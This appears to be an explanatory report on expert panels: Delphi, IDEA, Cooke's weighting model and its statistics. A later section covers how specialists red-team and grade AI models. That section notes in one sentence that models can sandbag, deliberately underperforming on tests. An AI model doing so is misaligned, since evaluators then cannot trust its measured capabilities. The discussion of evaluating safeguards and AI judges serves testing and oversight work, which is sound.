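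Allowing panellists to abstain stops a chair from forcing the toxicologist to estimate costs, but it can also make the panel overconfident. Suppose four outsiders would have answered, two with wide ranges and two with narrow ones. If the two with wide ranges abstain, the combined range gets narrower although nobody has learned anything. Confidence depends partly on temperament, so the convener should ask people to abstain when they lack relevant experience, not when they feel unsure. The panel's report should also state how many people answered each question, so that readers can tell when the "panel's estimate" is one person's.

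### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get a group's opinion without a meeting. A coordinator sends out a questionnaire, collects the answers anonymously, and returns a summary, such as the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. Members then revise their answers or explain why they still differ. The coordinator repeats this until the answers settle.

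Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague. But answers can converge without becoming more accurate. Suppose five members estimate 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80, and each then moves halfway toward the median of 30, giving 20, 25, 30, 35 and 55. The spread has halved, but the median hasn't changed. If the true value is 75, the member who estimated 80 was nearly right and has moved away from it. So a convener who reports that "the panel reached consensus after three rounds" has said little about accuracy. Hanea and colleagues think there isn't yet enough evidence to say which mix of rounds, feedback and discussion gives the most reliable answers.

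The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi with one round of real discussion. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and it grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions on biosecurity. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe how to run it:

- *Investigate.* Members research the questions and give private first estimates. They may consult anyone except each other.
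- *Discuss.* Members see everyone's estimates under code names. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks, for instance, what could make the true figure very high. The aim is to share evidence and find out whether people have read the question differently, not to reach agreement.
- *Estimate.* Members give second private estimates.
- *Aggregate.* An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

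Members choose their own confidence level instead of all giving a 90% range, because an earlier experiment found that people were less overconfident when they had to state their own confidence. The analyst therefore has to rescale the ranges before comparing them. To turn an 80% range into a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/80. For example, if a member gives a range of 20 to 50 homes with a best guess of 30 and 80% confidence, the 90% range is about 19 to 53. For a one-off event, such as whether a law will pass, members give only a lowest, a highest and a best probability.

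Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants and at most 15 to 20 questions in a day. They also suggest holding back background data until the discussion, because people who see a figure first tend to stay close to it. A convener can follow this advice and still show forecasters the recent trend, which often predicts better than they do, by waiting until they have given their first estimates and showing it before they give their second.

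In one example from the guide, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef, where the true figure was 0.14. In the first round, one member gave a figure so high that the group's average was 10.16, although everybody else said 0.50 or less. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The discussion clearly helped, but using the median would have removed most of the error without it, because the first-round median can't have been above 0.50.

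Larger tests are more informative. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) used the protocol to forecast geopolitical events, and it performed well against an equally weighted average and a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 people in eight groups estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Hanea, Hemming and Nane conclude in their review of such experiments that discussion can improve individual estimates and usually improves the group's. However, the same few researchers developed the protocol and ran much of this work, and the reviewers know of no large experiment that compares IDEA with its main rivals.

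In one alternative, the Sheffield method (SHELF), members discuss their private estimates and then agree on a single set of probabilities. In a small study with three experts, the agreed answer was better than any of their first estimates. SHELF may suit a panel that has to defend one position in public, but it brings back the pressure to conform and leaves no second set of individual answers to score.

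Some changes between rounds will also be noise. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, analysed 102 radiologists' readings of the same mammograms on two occasions, three to nine months apart. The typical radiologist reversed 21% of their own diagnoses without any new information. Thirteen physicians who read images of the lower spine twice reversed about 13% of theirs. Panel members should vary less, because they will usually remember what they wrote an hour ago. A chair can still distinguish reasoned changes from noise by asking everyone to note why they changed an estimate.

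### How status and confidence distort discussion

Reputation predicted accuracy poorly in Burgman's workshops, so members of a panel may defer to an eminent colleague who is no more accurate than they are. They may also make the opposite mistake and treat everyone as equally able. Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) studied this second mistake in pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China. Even when one partner was better at the task, the two gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight. They did so even after the researchers told them about the gap, and even when they could earn money by being right together.

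*Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may do this to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a hard decision. Members of small groups also tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which hides the differences further. The group's decisions can suffer greatly as a result. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes an experiment in which pairs judged faint visual patterns. Pairs whose members saw the patterns about equally well did better together than their better member did alone, but very unequal pairs did not.

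The members of a panel that covers several fields have unequal expertise on almost every sub-question, and the strongest member changes from one to the next. If the engineer and the economist settle every disagreement by averaging their estimates, they will make both the engineer's estimate of lead levels and the economist's estimate of costs less accurate.

Changing how people communicate may help. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that a weaker partner no longer lowered the pair's performance when the experimenters gave both partners a fixed, non-verbal way to show their confidence. But partners of equal ability gained less this way than from talking freely. Written ranges are also a fixed way to show confidence, so they might protect a panel in the same way. However, the pairs were judging faint patterns, which is very different from estimating the cost of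 new pipes, so the result may not carry over.

A chair might instead follow whoever is most confident. Litvinova and colleagues found that when a radiologist gave two conflicting diagnoses, choosing the more confident one tended to help in cases that most radiologists got right and hurt in cases that most got wrong. The first type was more common overall, so the rule is sensible inside a field. Outside it, the misleading cases may be more common, because familiar patterns most often have unfamiliar causes there.

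Criticism can also make experts overconfident. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* describes six studies of how people respond to learning they were wrong. In the laboratory, baseball fans predicted the results of pitches and investors estimated the prospects of start-ups, as did people who knew less about each subject. The table shows how often their judgements were too precise.

| Group | Before negative feedback | After negative feedback |
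|---|---|---|
| Experts (fans and investors) | 16.3% | 27.1% |
| Novices | 22.4% | 13.2% |

The experts had better habits than the novices at first, but worse ones by the end. The researchers think that criticism threatened the experts' view of themselves, and that they reacted by sounding more certain. This fits data from outside the laboratory, where US finance chiefs' predictions were 26% more likely to be too precise after the stock market had done worse than they projected. But bad quarters affect every finance chief at once, so something else about those periods could explain the change.

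Watching baseball is a weak form of expertise, and none of these experts sat on a panel. The study is still a reason not to tell members their test scores between the first and second estimates, when a defensive member could do the most damage. Rutgers reports that having experts write a short paragraph before the task about values important to them worked as a remedy. A chair who finds that awkward could at least show the first estimates without marking anyone as an outlier.

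### Averaging answers without false precision

The simplest way to combine ranges is to average the low figures, the best guesses and the high figures separately. Most users of IDEA do this, but the result can be badly misleading. Suppose one member is 90% sure that a figure lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both members think is unlikely to contain the figure. That range is also as narrow as it would be if they had agreed.

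The analyst can instead average the members' probabilities that the truth is below each possible value. In the example, the combined range then runs from about 0 to 11, with almost no probability in the middle, which correctly shows that the two members disagree.

This choice also affects the best guess. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. A few very high answers pulled the average of their best guesses up to 533, while the median of their combined probabilities was close to the true figure of 200.

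Across 570 such questions, the average of the best guesses was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of the equally weighted probabilities. Using the median therefore made errors about 32% smaller, though Cooke and colleagues call this a 46% improvement. This is a large gain for a change in arithmetic that needs no test questions.

To average probabilities, the analyst needs to know how each member spreads their belief across the range. IDEA's standard questions leave this open, since they don't say whether the best guess is a median or simply the likeliest value. A convener who plans to combine probabilities should therefore ask for three defined figures:

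- a low figure that the truth has a 5% chance of being below
- a middle figure that it is equally likely to be above or below
- a high figure that it has a 5% chance of being above

Hemming and colleagues warn that many experts find such questions hard, so members will need practice first.

### Cooke's classical model

Averaging everyone's probabilities equally repeats the mistake of Mahmoodi's pairs, because it gives the weakest member the same influence as the strongest. In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed an alternative, now called the classical model, which weights members by their performance on test questions. Scientists have used it to assess nuclear safety, foodborne disease, and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

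Members give the three figures just described, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, for both the test questions and the panel's real questions. These figures divide the possible answers into four ranges. If a member is well calibrated, the true answer should be below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low and middle figures 45% of the time, between the middle and high figures 45% of the time, and above the high figure 5% of the time. These are the expected shares, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

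The analyst then works out each member's weight:

1. Find the observed shares, s, of the N test questions whose true answers fell in each section.
2. Measure how far the observed shares are from the expected ones: I = the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four sections. An empty section adds nothing.
3. Calculate the calibration score, which is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI. Roughly, this is the chance that a perfectly calibrated member would do at least this badly through bad luck.
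4. Calculate the information score, which is higher when the member's ranges are narrower.
5. Multiply calibration by information to get the weight, or set the weight to zero if calibration is below a cutoff.
6. Divide each weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

The information score compares a member's answer with a background in which every value is equally likely. The background usually runs from the lowest figure anyone gave to the highest, plus a margin of 10%. For one question, the score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the sections of the range, where p is the probability the member gives a section and r is that section's share of the background. Suppose the background runs from 0 to 100 homes. A member who gives 20, 40 and 60 scores 0.56. One who gives 30, 40 and 50, a range half as wide, scores 1.15, which is about double.

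The table shows an example with ten test questions. The first member's ranges contained the truth eight times and the second member's four times, which is about how well the IT professionals and students did in McKenzie's experiment. The second member's ranges were also narrower, so that member has twice the first member's information score.

| | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Observed shares, s | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 |
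| I | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| 2NI | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration × information | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| Share of the weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The first member's 0.83 is the highest calibration score anyone can get on ten questions, because ten true answers can't divide exactly into the expected shares. The second member's higher information score makes almost no difference. Calibration scores within one panel often differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, while information scores differ much less, so nobody can make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

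The software tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the combined answer the best score on the test questions, so the analyst doesn't choose the cutoff by judgement. This often removes most of the panel. In 12 of the 33 studies in Colson and Cooke (2017), *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the combined answer was identical to a single expert's.

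In the most widely used version of the model, a member's weight on each question also depends on the width of their range. Members can reduce their influence on a question by giving a wide range. This would suit a panel whose members often judge questions outside their field, but only if they give wider ranges on those questions. McKenzie's participants did so for percentages but not for large quantities such as industry revenues. The calibration part of the weight doesn't vary by question, so a virologist who scores well on ten virology questions keeps that advantage on questions about costs.

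A panel that covers several fields should therefore calculate separate weights for each row of the convener's grid, using test questions from that row. Hanea and colleagues likewise say that test questions should cover every subfield, and note that little is known about whether experts can extend their knowledge to adjacent subfields.

### Whether ten questions justify such extreme weights

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists 49 studies, 23 of which used exactly ten test questions. Ten questions are enough to reveal overconfidence as severe as that of the second member in the example.

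They aren't enough to fix the weights precisely. Suppose the second member's ranges had contained the truth on two more questions about lead surveys, one where it fell below the range and one where it fell above. The member's calibration score would have been 0.10 instead of 0.002, and their share of the weight about 20% instead of 0.4%.

Luck can also give equally good members very different weights. Over many tests, a perfectly calibrated member's calibration score is spread evenly between 0 and 1. So if two such members have the same information score, one will get at least three times the other's weight in about a third of tests.

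An overconfident member's best guesses may still be accurate. The calibration score doesn't reward a best guess for being close to the truth, so the second member's could be closer than the first's. A panel that ignores someone whose only fault is giving ranges that are too narrow might lose useful knowledge. It could widen those ranges instead, but Cooke's model weights experts' judgements without adjusting them.

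For a real panel, a reasonable compromise might be to use the test only to remove members from any row in which they are clearly badly calibrated, and to give the remaining members equal weight in that row. Ten questions can support this limited use. The compromise would need testing against the full model, which has much more evidence behind it.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Researchers can rarely check an expert panel's answers to its real questions, because panels usually meet when the facts are unavailable. Instead, they use cross-validation, setting the experts' weights with some of the test questions and scoring the combined answers on the rest. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of each study's questions. For a study with ten questions, they averaged the results over all 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for scoring.

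Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, measured by calibration multiplied by information. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would happen about one time in 1,000. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

The total score hides a trade-off between calibration and informativeness. On questions not used to set the weights, equal weights gave wide ranges that reflected the panel's uncertainty, while performance weights gave much narrower, more informative ranges that were slightly less well calibrated. The average calibration score was 0.54 with equal weights and 0.43 with performance weights. A panel choosing between two similar designs may prefer the narrower ranges, but one warning about a rare disaster may prefer equal weights, because false precision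 could do more harm there than vagueness.

The advantage also depended on how well calibrated the panel's best expert was. When that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the total score with performance weights was 2.1 times the score with equal weights, compared with only 1.2 times when the calibration score was lower. About three quarters of the 530 experts in these studies failed a standard statistical test of calibration, though most panels had at least one who passed.

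For best guesses, performance weights added only a modest benefit. The plain average of best guesses was 1.65 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted answer, and 1.46 times as far as the answer from equally weighted probabilities. So once a panel combines probabilities correctly, performance weights reduce its typical error by only about another 11%. Even that figure may be too high, because Cooke and colleagues appear to have measured it on the same questions they used to set the weights.

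In 2008, Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the weights worked on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated the exercise and found a significant advantage for performance weights across a set of 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

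Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and used a coin to show why. One expert says heads has an 80% chance, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The two have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks better and gets four times the weight of the second. The pair then give the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head favours the second expert by the same amount, so the pair give the missing head only a 32% chance too.

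The example is correct but proves less than it seems to, because it starts from a perfectly even set of tosses, where removing any toss shifts the weights the wrong way. Averaged over all the sets a fair coin can produce, the method accurately estimates how well the weights would do on the next toss. A better reason to hold out several questions is that one answer can't show whether someone is calibrated, and even two barely can.

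Cross-validation also tests the method rather than the weights a particular panel ends up with. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out.

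Despite such swings, the differences between experts in most panels are probably not just luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers among the members of each panel, which gave each imaginary expert a random mix of real people's answers. If only luck separated the experts, two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score above 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. The researchers estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels, where equal weights would be as good.

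This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better calibrated than others on questions from the same test, and it fits the earlier finding that confidence is partly a personal habit. But it doesn't show that an expert who does well on test questions will do well on the panel's real ones, which are harder and may belong to another field. Cooke invented the model and helped write both the 33-study and the 49-study comparisons. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues ran another comparison without him in 2014. Colson and Cooke report that it covered 62 studies, tried every way of splitting their test questions, and found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights. But it too used only test questions, so a comparison on panels' real questions, once the answers are known, would be especially valuable.

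### When good test questions don't exist

A test question is useful only if it calls for the same kind of thinking as the real one. For some sub-questions, such as how many people might attempt a biological attack, the convener may find no suitable test questions. Bad test questions are probably worse than none, because they produce precise weights based on the wrong skill.

Without a test, the panel should use the grid to decide who answers which question, then average their probabilities with equal weight. Simulations and experiments suggest that five to twelve people are enough for a fairly stable average. With fewer than five, one extreme answer can move the result a lot. A panel that covers many fields will often have only one or two experts on a sub-question. The convener can then ask outside specialists for written estimates on that sub-question alone, which costs much less than adding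 them as members.

Sometimes the panel shouldn't combine its answers. If half the members put a risk at 2% because they accept one theory, and the other half put it at 40% because they accept another, the average is 21%, which fits neither theory. A minister would learn more from the two figures and a description of the evidence that would decide between the theories. When the panel does give one number, it should also publish the individual second estimates, as Hemming and colleagues recommend.

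The panel should also combine the answers to each sub-question before combining results across sub-questions, so that the economist's judgement of the costs stays separate from everyone else's guesses about them.

### Scoring the panel after the facts are known

A panel that couldn't test its members beforehand can still find out later how accurate they were. For each question, the secretary should record the date the answer should be known and the source that will settle it. If the panel estimates how many of 200 homes exceed the limit, for example, it should name the survey that will be used to check the estimate. Otherwise members may argue afterwards about whether they were right.

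Many questions take a long time to resolve. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could score less than a quarter of its questions after about three years. At that rate, a panel with 20 questions would have about four answers in the same period. A convener can get results sooner by adding a few questions on the same subjects that will resolve within months, such as what next quarter's water tests will show. An organisation that runs several panels can also combine a member's results across them, as long as it keeps separate records for each field.

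A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Otherwise, the secretary should set it aside rather than count it as a miss. A panel's advice can also change the outcome the panel predicted. If the city replaces its pipes because the panel warned of widespread lead, low readings in a later survey don't show that the warning was wrong.

The Brier score works well for yes-or-no questions, but it can miss a serious error. Someone who says 50% before each of 100 coin tosses scores 0.25 whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, even though in the second case they have failed to notice that the coin is loaded. The secretary should therefore also group the forecasts by stated probability and check how often the events in each group happened. For ranges, the secretary should count how many true answers fell in each of the four sections.

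Several versions of the panel's answer are worth scoring: the one it published, an equally weighted average, the average of the members who said the question was in their field, and a simple rule such as "no change". If the published answer is repeatedly less accurate than the simple rule, the panel needs a different method or shouldn't be making that type of forecast. The secretary should probably give members their own scores privately, and well before the next set of estimates, given how the experts in the Rutgers experiments reacted to bad news.

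An organisation can also score the declarations. After a few years, it could compare its members' accuracy, and the width of their ranges, on questions they had marked as inside, near and outside their field. Researchers have almost no data of this kind on credentialed experts. If members' "near" ranges miss the truth much more often than their "inside" ones, the convener will know that members underestimate how far those questions are from their field, and can send them to someone else.

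## Expert red-teaming and grading of AI systems

Subject specialists are usually the best judges of whether an AI model's answer about their subject is correct. The organisations that hire them also want to know whether the answer is dangerous and whether the model's safeguards are good enough. These questions can take a chemist or a psychiatrist outside their field with no obvious sign, because the topic is still chemistry or psychiatry.

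### How organisations recruit and use specialists

Vaccaro and colleagues describe specialists as mostly doing one of two jobs. A grader scores answers the model has already given, as in Google's test with 50 adversarial questions. A red-teamer writes the requests and tries to draw out harmful behaviour. AI companies use both employees and outsiders as red-teamers before releasing a model, and summarise the findings in a public report called a system card. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that many of these summaries are terse and give little detail about method, which makes it hard to tell who judged what.

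Organisers find their specialists in very different ways. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues chose three psychiatrists who differed in subspecialty, clinical approach and the patients they treat. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI sought as many contributors as possible for Humanity's Last Exam, their 2,500-question test for AI models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that they offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper, and that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions supplied questions. An organiser who picks three people can learn each one's background in detail but can't cover many narrow fields. A thousand contributors can cover many more, but the organiser has to take more of their competence on trust.

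AI companies have promised to measure much more than whether answers are correct. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, where "counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done otherwise. They also quote Anthropic's commitment to identify whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction.

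### Where the work leaves the specialist's field

Specialists judge outside their field when a grading form asks how likely someone is to act on an answer. That depends on who reads the answer and what else they would need to act on it, and a chemist may never have studied either. Jafari and colleagues asked psychiatrists to score the severity of the harm a reply could cause separately from its likelihood, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.91. The researchers think it more likely that the psychiatrists relied on an overall impression of risk than that the most harmful replies were also the ones people were most likely to follow. If so, the second score added almost nothing to the first.

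A red-teamer may also have to judge what the model could do for a more skilled user. Vaccaro and colleagues list several things that could increase the help a model gives, including practice with it, extra software around it and more computing time. A microbiologist who types 30 requests into a chat window has tested none of these. Thirty safe replies are also weak evidence that the model would handle similar requests safely, because a model that failed on 9.5% of them would still give 30 safe replies in a row about one time in 20. Models can also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on a test. The microbiologist can see that an answer is vague, but not whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

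Judging whether a safeguard is good enough requires knowledge of how the whole system works. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored how well AI models kept to their limits in conversations about chemistry and biology. Its scoring rules gave nearly full marks to any turn in which the system returned nothing, which makes sense as a measure of what users receive. But a chemist looking at an empty reply can't tell whether the model refused, a separate filter removed its answer, or the connection failed. The difference matters because a company could later change the filter and keep the same model.

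A convener can keep these questions by dividing them between experts. The chemist can say which kinds of detail would matter most if they were disclosed, and an engineer who tests safeguards can say how reliably the system withholds them.

### False alarms and false reassurance

A grader can raise a false alarm by judging something harmless to be dangerous, or give false reassurance by missing a real danger. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should treat a missed danger as the worse mistake. If it is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, for example, any danger that is more than about 5% likely is worth acting on. False alarms also do harm, since they can hold back a useful model, and after several of them people may stop listening. It is better for graders to give honest probabilities and let whoever decides on the release weigh the two kinds of mistake. If graders raise their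 scores to be safe, that person can't tell how much of a score reflects evidence and how much reflects caution.

Specialists gave false reassurance in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Most of the biology and biosecurity experts didn't expect AI to reach a particular virology score before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it. Concluding from that score that novices could now do the laboratory work would have been the opposite mistake, since Hong's trial found no clear evidence that they could.

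FUSE documents both kinds of error more directly, but the grader was an AI model. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to judge how 12 other models handled chemical and biological requests. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety then scored 50 of the conversations for how well the model kept to its limits, and 50 single answers for how harmful they were. Their score sheets didn't show which model had produced an item or how the AI judge had scored it.

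The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the specialists, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for the conversations and 0.63 for the answers. But on a scale of 0 to 100, its scores averaged 23.8 points higher than theirs for the conversations and 18.4 points higher for the answers. Since a high score is good for a conversation but bad for an answer, the judge rated the conversations too favorably and the answers too harshly. The table shows the median gap between the judge's score and the specialists' average.

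| Specialists' majority verdict | Conversations (high score = safer) | Answers (high score = more harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The judge understated the danger most in conversations that specialists considered unsafe and overstated it most in answers they considered safe. A judge that gave nearly everything a fairly high score would produce both patterns, so it may have used too little of the scale rather than misunderstood the chemistry. Jin and colleagues sensibly use its scores only to rank models, not to say how dangerous any of them is. A stronger judge might do better. These figures also measure error only if the specialists were right, which is easier to assume for the chemistry in an answer than for a model's behaviour under pressure.

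### Three psychiatrists who disagreed

In Jafari's study, three qualified psychiatrists disagreed badly when they scored 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. They used a five-point scale for each of eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and severity of harm. They disagreed even though they had first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, practising on examples and discussing where their scores differed.

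The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the replies. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors.

Agreement was lowest on how clearly a reply set out the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. A more lenient colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews afterwards showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

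The psychiatrists also differed in their general priorities. The lenient one asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. The strict one cared most about whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances, and the third about whether it would lead the person to seek help. Jafari and colleagues call these clinical frameworks and consider all three legitimate. They argue that an average of the scores represents nobody's clinical judgement. They also doubt that a longer calibration session would have helped, since it might only have taught the psychiatrists to conform.

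That seems too pessimistic about the factor with the worst agreement. Graders could mark separately on a form whether the reply discloses that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. They should nearly always agree on both. They would still disagree about which a good reply needs, but that is partly a question of AI policy, which psychiatric training doesn't settle.

The experts disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage. But the difference between topics was modest, with scores differing from the group's mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

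The paper is also inconsistent about its two harm scales. The methods section gives 5 as the best score on every factor, but the results section treats a higher harm score as more harm. The strict psychiatrist's harm scores averaged above 4.7, so they judged the replies either almost harmless or extremely harmful, depending on which section is right. Jafari and colleagues use the results section's reading and present the scores as part of a consistently strict outlook. If the methods section is right, this psychiatrist found the replies unhelpful but safe, which is a very different message for a developer.

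### Why agreement is a poor test of competence

The FUSE specialists agreed with one another far more than the psychiatrists did, with an ICC of 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the answers. One reason may be that chemical and biological safety is a more settled subject than mental health. But the ICC also depends on how much the items vary in quality. Suppose that differences between graders, together with their slips, add a variance of 1 to the scores in each of two studies. If the true quality of the items has a variance of 9 in the first study and only 0.37 in the second, the ICC will be 0.90 in the first and 0.27 in the second, even though the second study's graders are no worse. This effect could explain some of the contrast between the specialists and the psychiatrists, so a convener shouldn't rank professions by their ICCs.

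The FUSE specialists agreed least about how far an answer went beyond publicly available information. Two of them gave average scores of about 4 out of 25, while the third averaged nearly 10. This part of the score is the closest to the "counterfactual assistance" that companies have promised to track. Grading it requires knowing both the chemistry and what a determined person could find without the model. The specialists may have disagreed because the question took them to the edge of their field, but they may also have simply used the scale differently.

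A convener therefore can't tell from disagreement alone that someone is judging outside their field. All three psychiatrists were qualified to judge whether a reply was clinically sound, yet they scored correctness very differently. Qualified people may also disagree with themselves, like the radiologists who reversed a fifth of their own diagnoses. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement came from this kind of inconsistency.

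Graders can also agree with each other when they are all judging outside their field. At Curtis Weeks's trial, the psychologist and the orthopaedic surgeon agreed that spitting could transmit HIV. Three chemists who have never tested a language model might all take one refusal as proof that the model is safe, and their scores would then have an excellent ICC. Graders with the same training are likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge. The convener could check the scores against more than consensus by including some items that other specialists have already checked thoroughly.

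### Humanity's Last Exam

Reviewers of exam questions for AI models can also reach the edge of their knowledge. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam wanted questions that the best AI models of the time couldn't answer, and built the test in four stages:

1. A contributor wrote a question with an answer and an explanation.
2. Several leading AI models tried to answer it, and the question went forward only if they failed. About 13,000 questions came through from more than 70,000 attempts.
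3. Reviewers with graduate degrees picked questions in their own domain and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews.
4. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set from the best of these.

A reviewer's domain could be much broader than the field a question needed. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A reviewer with a biology doctorate is in the right domain, but probably very few anatomists could answer that from memory. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", but also explains that reviewers didn't have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. Approval could therefore mean only that a question was clear and looked difficult. GPQA had a stronger check, because other specialists had to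 answer its questions themselves.

The second stage made careful checking more important because it was more likely to pass questions with wrong answers. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will appear to fail, and the question will go forward. If contributors gave wrong answers in 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, and the models never gave the same wrong answers, all 2,100 would reach the reviewers and make up 16% of the 13,000 questions there. The 3% is invented, and some attempts were probably retries of the same question, but the example shows how a low error rate among contributors can become a high one in the test.

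In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading when compared with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

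The test's makers, Phan and colleagues, replied in a revised version of their paper. After auditing samples of the questions, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the whole test. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%. It rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method.

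The number of objections needed to count an answer as wrong can make a large difference. If three reviewers each independently reject 5% of correct answers, at least one will object to about 14% of correct answers, but two or more will object to fewer than 1%. The makers therefore have good reason not to count an answer as wrong after a single objection. However, requiring a second objection can also overrule the only reviewer in the right field. If only one of three biologists has dissected a hummingbird, the convener should want to know that before counting votes.

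FutureHouse's method may have flagged some correct answers as wrong. The test accepts questions based on unpublished research, and an auditor who compares their answers with published papers may find only contrary evidence. But readers cannot independently check an answer that rests on one contributor's unpublished work. The true error rate in chemistry and biology could be somewhat below the makers' 18%, or it could be above FutureHouse's 29%, because experts can all miss the same mistake.

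These errors matter more as models improve. If all the disputed answers were wrong, a model that was always right would score only about 85%. If a model scored 75%, faulty answers in the test could account for more than half of the 25 points it missed. The real share would probably be smaller, because experts can dispute an answer that is right.

The makers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep revising, and have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. A smaller set is more trustworthy only if people from the right narrow fields rechecked the answers and had enough time. Anyone relying on a refined test should therefore ask who checked each answer and how.

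### A record sheet for graders

A score alone doesn't show whether the grader was competent to give it. The sheet below includes that information. In this example, a fictional psychiatrist grades one AI reply to a person who has barely slept for a week and feels unusually energetic.

| Entry | Is the advice clinically sound? | Would it lead this person to seek help? | Would the model still give this advice late in a long conversation? |
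|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Inside | Near | Outside |
| Score | 4 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 | None |
| Confidence | 90% | 60% | None |
| Basis for the score | Treats this condition every week and checked the advice against a guideline | Experience with patients in person, none with chatbot users | A single reply can't show this |
| Referral | None needed | Researcher who studies how people use chatbots | Engineer who tests models in long conversations |

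If asked for one overall score, the psychiatrist might have given this reply a 4, and a developer might have taken that as evidence about all three questions. Separate scores also let the psychiatrist skip one question and still grade the others.

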